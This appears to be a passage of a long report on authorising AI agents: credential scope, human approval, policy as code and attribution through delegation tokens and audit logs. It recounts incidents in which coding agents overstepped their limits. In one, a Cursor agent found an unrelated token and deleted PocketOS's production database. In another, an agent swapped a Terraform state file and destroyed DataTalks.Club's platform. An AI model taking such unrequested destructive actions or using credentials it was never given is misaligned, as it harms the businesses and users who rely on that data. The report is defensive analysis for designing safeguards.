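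Surapani and colleagues stress that a caveat works only if the service can interpret it. For example, a service can check "test servers only" if the servers have reliable labels, but it can't check "unused servers only" if nobody has defined "unused". Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a model selects the initial scope to suit the task, and cryptography then stops later steps from widening it. If the model selects too broad a scope at the start, the signatures will still enforce that scope.

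### Permissions as relationships

Ibrahim and Li instead keep the permissions in a central graph. They build on relationship-based access control, in which a system grants access based on how people and resources are connected. For example, Bob may open a file because he is a listed viewer of the folder that contains it. They add agents to the graph and treat delegation as another kind of connection.

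In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department's area, which contains a folder that Bob may view. When the agent tries to open the folder, the system computes two sets. One contains the agents with active sessions in the folder's area, and the other contains the agents that a person who may view the folder has delegated to, directly or through other agents. The agent can open the folder only if it belongs to both sets. If the hour runs out or someone ends the session, the agent no longer belongs to both and loses access.

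Ibrahim and Li's conditions resemble *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* but don't match it exactly. They require a user with access, an active session in the right area, and a resource within the limits of the delegation. The task restricts the agent only to the extent that someone has written it into those limits. An advantage over tokens is that a change to the graph takes effect at the next check. The disadvantage is that agents must send their requests through a program that checks the graph, and all the parties must trust whoever runs it.

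### How a stray credential undoes the intersection

Suppose a colleague at the retailer once saved a token in a file that the agent can read. The token can manage domain names, read job schedules and delete production servers. Call this set *F*. The provider checks each request against whichever credential comes with it. The agent can send one request with its own credential and the next with the token, so the operations within its reach are now

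*E* ∪ *F*

Because the agent can use either token, an operation that previously had to pass every permission check now has to pass only one. Between them, the tokens let the agent list servers, read activity, delete test servers, manage domains, read schedules and delete production servers. Its authority has not changed, because nobody gave it the second token for this task. Each further credential on the machine adds another set of permissions, even if those permissions suited the job the credential was created for.

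Caveats on one macaroon don't restrict a different token, and a permission graph doesn't help if the agent can bypass it and call the provider directly. One answer is to keep keys away from the agent altogether. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a separate program holds the credentials. The user approves a standard description of an operation, and the program carries out the matching operation. This works for the keys the program holds, but not for those that people have forgotten.

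### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's database to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which blames both Railway and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

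According to Crane, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in staging, a separate testing environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided, without asking, to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a disk that Railway attaches to a service. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line program. The agent then used `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API a single command, which deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds.

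Railway's API asked for no confirmation. The volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old. The next morning was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. (Crane also published the agent's "confession", which raises a question about evidence more than about permissions.)

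Railway replied within days. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The API accepted the request as it would have one from a deployment script. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older API route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

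Abdelwahab also reports that Railway recovered all the data. He explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane confirmed the recovery in an April 27 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The three-month gap existed when Crane described it, and the recovery later closed it.

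### Whether narrower tokens existed

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full access. Abdelwahab disagrees. He lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, plus a separate system for apps that act on a user's behalf. He says PocketOS's token was account-wide, the broadest kind available.

Documentation from before the incident supports Railway's position on environments. In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* described project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. A staging token would not have worked on the production database. According to Railway's instructions from November 2025, its command-line program also accepted project tokens.

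Crane has a better case on which operations a token allows. Railway's documentation distinguishes these tokens by how much of a customer's property they reach, and describes none that can change domains but not delete volumes. This weakens Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed". PocketOS wanted a token for custom domains, which usually point to the production service. The narrowest token for that job would probably have covered the whole production environment, including the database if it was in the same project. The job needed two operations, but the token would apparently have allowed volume deletion as well.

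A project token may not have worked for domains anyway. In a support thread, *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, Railway's support bot tells a customer that the command-line program accepts project tokens only for deployment commands. If domain commands are not deployment commands, PocketOS needed a broader token. Another customer, wuguishifu, complains in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN returns "Unauthorized"* that a token tied to one environment cannot be used to create or delete environments.

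Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because although PocketOS could have used a token with less access, even that token would probably have had too much.

### What each party could have restricted

PocketOS had the simplest options. It could have deleted the token after the domain work, kept it in a secret store, or run the agent in a container that held only the files for its task. It could also have kept a recent backup with another company, which would have limited the damage without restricting anyone.

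Leaving a powerful token on a developer's machine was not an odd choice, however. Railway's *Public API* still recommends account tokens for personal scripts and local development, and coding agents work on the same machines. Stored secrets are a risk even without agents. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) discloses that in October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway and decrypted customers' variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys, in up to 1.85% of workspaces.

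Cursor's software could see both the staging task and the command before the command ran. It could have blocked access to unrelated files or held any command that contacted an outside API. Crane says that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and that PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings. But such rules are text for the model to read, and Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot serve as an enforcement point, because the model that proposes an action would also decide whether the rule forbids it. A sandbox that blocks access to files and network addresses works whatever the model decides, although it can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one at an address it allows.

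Railway could have blocked the deletion even if every earlier control failed, but it received only a valid token and a volume's identifier. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which checks close to the resource are harder to bypass than checks close to the model, but have less information about the task and its purpose. They recommend several checks for this reason.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The agent can still order a deletion, but the delay gives people time to notice. This helps more with a database that customers use every day than with an archive. Customers also can't count on getting deleted data back, as PocketOS did. In mid-2026, persone950 reported in *Database Recovery* that they had deleted a production database by mistake and had no backup. Railway's support bot answered that the company does not recover data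 lost through users' own actions.

Tokens that allow only certain operations would address the cause more directly. Railway already limits project members this way. According to its security guide, a member with the Editor role can deploy software but can't delete services or the project. Railway could offer tokens with the same restriction.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and leaves no tokens on disk. He claims that an agent cannot go rogue there. That may be true of requests sent through the server, but an agent can still use a token it finds elsewhere. For agents working in a user's terminal, Railway still recommends the command-line program with the user's own login, which gives the agent the user's full credentials.

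### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising agents and rate three configurations against them on a scale of complete, substantial, partial and none. The first is a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and OAuth, a standard for granting apps limited access to an account. The second is Amazon's Bedrock Agents.

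| Requirement | What it demands | MCP with OAuth, one company | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every call traces back through a verified chain of people and programs | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | Software can check the permitted operations, resources, recipients, time, depth and purpose | Substantial | Partial |
| Attenuation | No step passes on more than it received | None | None |
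| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining sources it may read separately | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, and people can withdraw it | Substantial | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model checks each call and can block it | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can quietly alter the records, which lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial |

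In the third configuration, an agent at one company passes work to an agent at another, and the two companies share no login system, policies or logs. This configuration rates "none" on all seven requirements. Surapani and colleagues based the case on what existing protocols can do because they found no documented example to assess. They conclude more broadly that no deployment described in the 89 sources they reviewed meets all seven requirements across organisations.

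Surapani and colleagues derived the requirements from failures identified in the same review, so existing systems could be expected to fall short, and they don't claim that the list is complete. The ratings are still informative because they differ between systems. Amazon's platform does better on attribution and audit, while the MCP configuration does better on explicit delegation. Both fail on attenuation, which they convincingly explain by noting that the components pass along a credential without a description of the task it was issued for.

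The PocketOS case makes their advice on priorities less convincing. They suggest that a company with a single agent, preconfigured tools and no sub-agents should begin with attributability, runtime enforcement and audit, and can add explicit delegation, attenuation and time limits as its systems grow. PocketOS's delegation chain was about that short, though its agent could run any command and Railway was a separate company. Railway checked the request and found a valid token. The problem was that the token, meant for managing domains, could also delete databases and was still stored in a file when the agent searched for one. Where an agent can read a developer's files, explicit delegation and time limits should be among the first controls.

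## What a human approval does to responsibility

Approving an agent's action means deciding that a particular action, ready to run, may go ahead. In the retailer's chain, the platform engineer who read the plan and let Terraform delete five servers gave an approval. The engineer who typed "remove the unused test servers" made a request, because the agent had not yet chosen its steps and no list of servers existed.

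A change that needs approval waits until a person approves it, whereas a change that someone is only watching goes ahead unless they step in. If that person is away, a deletion is delayed in the first case and goes through in the second.

Watching an agent can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervising the agent made people less likely to fall for the manipulation, largely because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page, and some missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

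The power to stop a run is useful only to someone who notices the problem in time. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 public incidents involving coding agents. No report described anyone noticing before the action began, and in 16 cases the person noticed only after the damage. Intervening fully contained the problem in six cases. One user typed "STOP" during unrequested edits, and the agent stopped editing but reverted the files without checking for unsaved work. Yan selected cases in which a control had apparently failed, so the counts can't show how often people stop an agent successfully. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so even someone watching closely could hardly have saved it.

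### What an approval needs

Anyone who approves a change can be asked why they did. They also become responsible for its effects if they had accurate information about those effects, the competence to understand it, enough time, and a real option to refuse. Even then, the requester and the deployer remain accountable too.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why the approver's information matters. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the user approves. The user has agreed to send a report, but not the raw invoices, so it would be unfair to hold them to the approval.

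Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
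| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance, so it is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped. It is clearer that reviewers made better decisions when the prompt showed them more, although even with the best prompt they approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

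Nobody knows every effect of a change, but excusing ignorance would reward people for not reading. Approvers should therefore be held responsible for what a careful reviewer would have learned from the material in front of them, or from an obvious question. Someone who skips a plan that lists a production database is no less responsible than someone who read it. The approval also has to cover the action that actually runs. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.

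An approver's competence matters because a finance manager who approves a Terraform plan they can't read delays the change without checking it. Even if their lack of competence excuses them for the change itself, they still have to explain why they accepted the role, and whoever gave it to them has to explain that choice. People also find it hard to judge their own competence. Of the 115 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, whereas almost half of the 18 they interviewed described partial understanding or none.

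Reviewers with the full log took more than twice as long as those with a short description, as the table shows. During an outage, though, an engineer may have only one minute to decide, and waiting also does harm. It seems fair to judge that engineer by what a competent person could do in a minute. A company that makes every approval hurried by sending its engineers prompts all day can't expect the same allowance.

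Finally, suppose the pipeline goes ahead after ten minutes whether or not anyone answers, or a manager reprimands whoever delays a release. An approval then shows little more than that someone was present. The manager who applies such pressure is answerable too, but an engineer who knows that a plan will destroy customers' data still shouldn't approve it just because the manager is impatient. An approver with no real power to refuse risks becoming what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

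### The DataTalks.Club deletion

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, describes an incident that tests all four conditions. Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a new website to AWS. He decided to add the site to the Terraform setup that already managed his course platform's production servers and database. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

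He began deploying at about 10 p.m. on Thursday, February 26. He had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. He let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, and saw a long list of resources that Terraform was about to create, although the infrastructure already existed. He stopped the agent and asked why. Terraform was creating everything again because it had no state file. By the time he cancelled the command, it had created some duplicates.

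Grigorev told the agent to use AWS's command-line program to identify the new resources, so that it could delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer and moved the archive to the new one. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the production platform.

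The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletions with its current method. It said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he did not stop it. The command deleted the production database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform's infrastructure. He found out when he checked the course website and it was down.

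The deleted database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automatic backups were gone too. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a backup that he couldn't see from his account and used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He said he had treated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as commands he could delegate, and that doing so had removed the last safety layer.

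### Was it his fault?

It isn't clear that Grigorev approved the command. In his post, he says only that he didn't stop it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it" when the agent suggested `terraform destroy`. By this account he agreed, at least in his own mind, but the agent didn't need to wait for his approval because he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts.

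Suppose he did agree. He was certainly competent to decide, and he could really have refused, since he had stopped the agent earlier that evening and had no boss pressing him. He had little time to decide because nothing made the agent pause. The main failure was that he lacked accurate information. He thought he was agreeing to delete some duplicates, and the agent's explanation didn't correct him, because Terraform had also created the production platform.

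A careful reviewer would have asked for a list of what would be deleted before letting a "destroy" command run. Grigorev told Rootly that he had earlier asked the agent to show him such a list before deleting, so he bears some responsibility for not insisting on it. But he had agreed only to delete duplicates, and that approval did not extend to the course platform.

His statement is still largely right because of choices that had little to do with that moment. As the deployer, with plenty of time and a good understanding of Terraform, he put two projects under one state file against advice, gave the agent access to production, turned off the prompts, and relied on backups he had never fully tested. He was also the requester and the only possible approver, so it makes little practical difference which role the fault belongs to. At a larger company, the engineer watching the screen might have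 taken the blame for a setup someone else had chosen.

### Reading a Terraform plan

A plan marks each resource with a symbol: a plus sign for creation, a minus sign for deletion, a tilde for a change in place, and both plus and minus for replacement, which is deletion followed by re-creation. The last line gives totals. A reviewer compares the totals with the intended change, checks deletions and replacements closely, and traces anything unexpected back to the configuration. If the team saves the plan to a file, Terraform can apply exactly that plan, and it rejects the file if the state has changed since. Without a saved file, `terraform apply` calculates a new plan, which may differ from the one a colleague read earlier.

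Grigorev told Rootly that he had expected five or six new resources in the first plan, but the agent reported about a hundred. Anyone asked to approve that plan would have had a good reason to refuse.

A plan for the later destroy command might have been less help, because a plan is only as reliable as the state file it is based on. Terraform had built the duplicates from the same configuration as the originals, so both sets would have had the same labels in Terraform. A reviewer expecting to delete a duplicate network would have seen a network with the right label. They could have discovered the swap only by noticing an item that had no duplicate or by comparing the identifiers with those in the AWS account.

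Other effects are easy to miss in the plan or do not appear at all. A small edit can force Terraform to replace a database, and the only warning may be a symbol halfway down a long list. The plan does not show that deleting a database may also delete its backups. If the configuration runs a script, the plan does not show what the script will do. It also does not show who relies on a server, which is how the retailer's platform engineer came to approve deleting the billing server. The engineer is responsible for approving the deletion of five test servers and should have asked how anyone knew they were unused.

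### Rules written in advance

A team can write rules as files that software checks against every plan, instead of asking a person to approve each one. This is called policy as code, and common tools for it include HashiCorp's Sentinel and the open-source Open Policy Agent. One rule might reject any plan that deletes a production database. Another might let a plan through without review if it only adds test servers.

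When a rule lets a change through, its author has judged a whole class of changes, perhaps a year earlier, but nobody has judged that particular change. The author has more time than someone facing an approval prompt, and often more expertise, but knows less about the specific case. The author should therefore answer for the cases they could have expected the rule to cover. For instance, the author of a 14-day rule for the retailer's test servers should have thought of monthly jobs, but can hardly foresee every mistaken label. Whoever keeps an outdated rule in force also shares responsibility for it.

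Grigorev added two simple rules of this kind after the deletion. A setting in his Terraform configuration now stops Terraform from destroying the database, and AWS's deletion protection blocks any request to delete it. He acknowledges that someone could switch both off from the command line, but they would still have prevented the accident, because nobody that night was trying to delete the production database.

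Writing rules in advance helps only if the rules decide whether an action may go ahead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked each action individually. Another wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group without them.

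The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan's data don't show why. The categories were broad and nothing real was at stake, so engineers writing rules for production might do better. But a company policy of "ask a human" still leaves the decision to the person who receives the prompt, and that person needs the same information and time as any other approver.

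Sometimes the person who writes the rules does everything right and the software still fails. In one incident in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, a developer using Google's Gemini CLI wrote rules forbidding dangerous commands and checked that all 14 were active. The agent then twice deleted a branch of the code, because the program had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands. The developer could reasonably rely on that check, so the company that built the control has more to explain.

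### How people approve agents' actions

People approve most of the actions that agents ask permission to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the acceptance rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face constant prompts stop reading them. But most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

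Anthropic reports a study that tested whether people notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The study had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

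People are probably more careful with their own servers than the result suggests. The testers had no production database to lose, and they may have assumed the test environment was safe. Anthropic published the study to support replacing human approval with its own automatic reviewer. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although even testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands.

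Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

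Many people stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, prompts showed a command without its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, so some of them have switched from approving to watching. Watching may suit code, which they can review before using it, better than it suits a live database.

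A tired engineer who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it still has to explain that approval. But a company that sends an engineer fifty prompts a day can predict that some will be approved unread, so it shouldn't count the engineer's approval as its main protection.

### Asking less often

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval only when an action matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The gate blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Developers seem willing to review requests selected this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted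 agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

A person or program has to sort the actions correctly before anyone asks for approval, which is difficult. Grigorev thought he was removing duplicates he could easily rebuild, so an approval gate that relied on his description would have let the command through. Sorting by what a command could reach is safer. A command able to delete a production database should wait for approval even if everyone expects it to delete something else.

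Another response is to have a second model review each action. Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the study that compared it with paid testers. In one internal case, it stopped an agent from shutting down jobs across about two thousand Kubernetes pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. It rarely interrupts people, and neither do similar products. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak at Cursor, reports that the company's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats involve any interruption. OpenAI found that its reviewer for the coding agent Codex approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it.

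These reviewers have trouble judging whether the user consented to an action, which is the question that matters for responsibility. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's history.

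OpenAI's documentation calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent gains no new access, but the swap removes a person who could have been asked to explain the decision. The people who turned automatic review on and the company that built it are left to answer for its decisions. That may be an improvement if the person was approving everything anyway, because those still accountable can measure how often the automatic reviewer fails and correct it.

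Anthropic found that people miss most dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The two are compatible if people read a few important plans more carefully than a stream of small commands. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of permission prompts. However, these plans outline coding work and are not Terraform plans, and people may reject them over matters of taste. Nobody seems to have planted a dangerous deletion in a Terraform plan and counted how many engineers caught it.

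Grigorev's agents no longer run Terraform commands. He again reads every plan himself and carries out every destructive action. This is practical for one person with a small platform. A larger company can require a second engineer's approval, as Amazon later did for access to production, but the second engineer also has to read the plan and may be tempted to trust that the first one did.

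## Whose name appears on the action

When a second engineer approves a plan, the pipeline's run history records that engineer's name. The infrastructure provider's log usually shows a different name for the same change. In the retailer's case, it showed the pipeline's role.

Attribution means linking an action to the people and systems that requested, authorised and performed it. A log entry rarely does all of this, because the system that receives a command records the identity attached to the credential that came with it. The same agent can therefore appear under four kinds of name:

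- the user's, if the agent runs in an engineer's terminal with the engineer's login
- its own, if the deployer has given it a separate identity
- a shared service account's, if several programs use one login
- a pipeline's, if the agent only proposes changes and a pipeline makes them

### Impersonation and on-behalf-of access

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from on-behalf-of access, which it calls "delegation". In impersonation, a program acts under someone else's identity and presents only that identity to the receiving system. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues write that if A impersonates B, then "A is B" within the rights that the token grants. In on-behalf-of access, the program keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can identify both the program and the person it represents.

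Impersonation and excessive permission are separate problems. A token that carries only the engineer's name hides the agent's involvement, even if it lets the agent read just one file for one minute. An agent that appears under its own name may still have permission to delete everything.

Services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) goes further, claiming that the two can't be distinguished in any downstream log. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds software for governing agents. Their claim is slightly too strong, because a log may also record the network address or the program that sent the request. But an agent on an engineer's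 laptop shares the engineer's address and often uses the same command-line program.

When an agent acts through an engineer's account, the engineer may be unable to prove that the agent sent a command they never saw, or can falsely blame the agent for a command they typed themselves. The company also can't list everything the agent did last month, or block the agent without locking out the engineer.

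The receiving system may also mistake an agent for the person whose credentials it uses. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the record, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

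A shared service account has the opposite defect. It shows that a program acted, but not for whom. If forty engineers can message the retailer's agent, any of them could have requested an action logged under its service account.

On-behalf-of access solves both problems when one person gives one agent a task, but it fits a team less well. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that work for several people with different permissions in a shared channel. Suppose one engineer asks the retailer's agent to remove unused test servers, and another replies, "Do the staging ones too." The agent may treat this as a single task, but the staging deletions should appear under the second engineer's name.

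### Reading a delegation token

RFC 8693 defines how a program exchanges one token for another and how the new token can name several parties. Suppose the retailer's sub-agent needs to list the test servers. It asks the company's login service for a token and sends two existing ones, a subject token that represents the engineer and an actor token that represents the sub-agent. If the sub-agent sent only the subject token, it could get a token for impersonation but not one that names both parties.

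The login service might return a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://servers.retailer.example",
  "exp": 1796202000,
  "sub": "engineer@retailer.example",
  "scope": "servers:list activity:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "list-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "cleanup-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, here the retailer's login service, which signs the token.
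- `aud` is the audience, the service that should accept the token.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. This token expires at 9 a.m. UTC on December 2, 2026.
- `sub` is the subject, the engineer on whose behalf the call takes place.
- `scope` lists the permitted operations, which are listing servers and reading their activity.
- The outer `act`, short for actor, names the sub-agent, which is making the call.
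- The inner `act` names the main agent, which handed the task to the sub-agent.

The history therefore runs from the subject to the innermost actor and then outwards. Here, the engineer asked the clean-up agent, which asked the sub-agent. For a longer chain, the login service would add more layers.

Under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision on the token's top-level contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the platform team has just banned the clean-up agent for deleting the wrong servers, the receiving service can't use the inner `act` to refuse that agent's sub-agent, so the login service would have to withhold the token.

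The chain of names also depends on trusting the login service, because neither the engineer nor the clean-up agent has signed anything in this token. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whom to trust. This may be fine within the retailer, which runs its own login service, but an outside company would have to trust what the retailer says about agents the company has never dealt with. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found no widely deployed token format with an explicit chain of delegation that others can verify cryptographically.

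The standard also has no field for the engineer's message or for an approval, so the token would look the same if the engineer had asked for a list of the busiest servers. It lets a program request a narrower token for the next step but does not require one. Exchanging a token does not tie the new one closely to the old one, so the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, even after the engineer's original token is cancelled.

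### What real systems record

A token can name the engineer and both agents, but this helps an investigator only if the receiving system accepts the token and records its contents. Common infrastructure tools have their own ways of recording names.

In AWS, a program usually gets short-lived credentials by assuming a role. CloudTrail then records the role and a session name. The program picks the session name, which may be a username, a run number or a meaningless default. The program can also set a field called source identity when it assumes the role. Nobody can change that value during the session, and it carries over if the program then assumes another role. An administrator can refuse the role to any program that leaves the field empty.

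The retailer could therefore have CloudTrail show the pipeline's role, the run number as the session name, and the engineer as the source identity. But AWS would not check that the engineer had asked for anything. If the agent could fill in the source identity, CloudTrail would contain only the agent's claim about who sent the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu warn about a similar design, in which an agent's software passes along a caller's name and the next system accepts it as true. The retailer's pipeline should take the engineer's name from the chat login and prevent the agent from editing it.

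In Kubernetes, "impersonation" means something closer to on-behalf-of access. A program logs in as itself and names another user in its request. If it has permission to impersonate that user, Kubernetes applies that user's permissions to the request, and the audit log can record both identities. If an agent instead uses the engineer's login, the log records only the engineer's identity. Audit logging has to be turned on in both cases.

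GitHub Actions, GitHub's deployment pipeline, records the actor, who started the original run, separately from the triggering actor, who started the current attempt. If one engineer merges a change and a colleague reruns a failed job, the two fields contain different names, and the rerun still uses the first engineer's privileges. In a pipeline like the retailer's, where merging the agent's pull request starts the run, the actor would be whoever merged it, and neither field would name the engineer who asked for the clean-up.

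Git, which most teams use to keep the history of their code, records an author, who wrote a change, and a committer, who added it to the history. Both names come from settings on the computer that makes the commit, and Git does not verify them. An agent working on an engineer's laptop will normally commit under the engineer's name. A cryptographic signature can tie a commit to a key, but the agent may also be able to use the engineer's key.

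In the retailer's chain, the requester's name can drop out at two handovers, first when the agent opens the pull request and again when the pipeline calls the provider:

| Step | Identity that the receiving system sees | How to keep a link to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer messages the agent | The engineer's chat login | Keep the message |
| The agent opens a pull request | The agent's token | Have the agent's software attach a link to the message |
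| A platform engineer merges it | The platform engineer's login | Keep the link in the pull request |
| The pipeline calls the provider | The pipeline's role | Use the run number as the session name, or the engineer as the source identity |

The engineer's name does not have to appear in every record. If the session name is the run number, an investigator can trace the deletion to the run, then to the pull request, and then to the engineer's message, as long as each record still exists and nobody has altered it. For a run that starts with an alert, the records should lead to the response plan and to whoever last changed it.

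### Names on infrastructure pull requests

Pull requests provide the best evidence of how often the visible name is incomplete. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed files for infrastructure tools, mostly Terraform. They were opened between January 2025 and May 2026 in 49,241 GitHub repositories.

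They labelled a pull request as the work of a disclosed agent if an agent's account had opened it or if its description or other metadata carried an agent's signature. They then searched every commit in the remaining pull requests for traces such as an agent's email address, a line naming an agent as co-author, or the words "Generated with Claude Code". If a commit contained such a trace but a developer or an ordinary bot had opened the pull request, they labelled the pull request as the work of a silent agent. Most of these bots propose newer versions of software components.

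| Group | Pull requests | Merged | Gap to human pull requests in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (no agent trace found) | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
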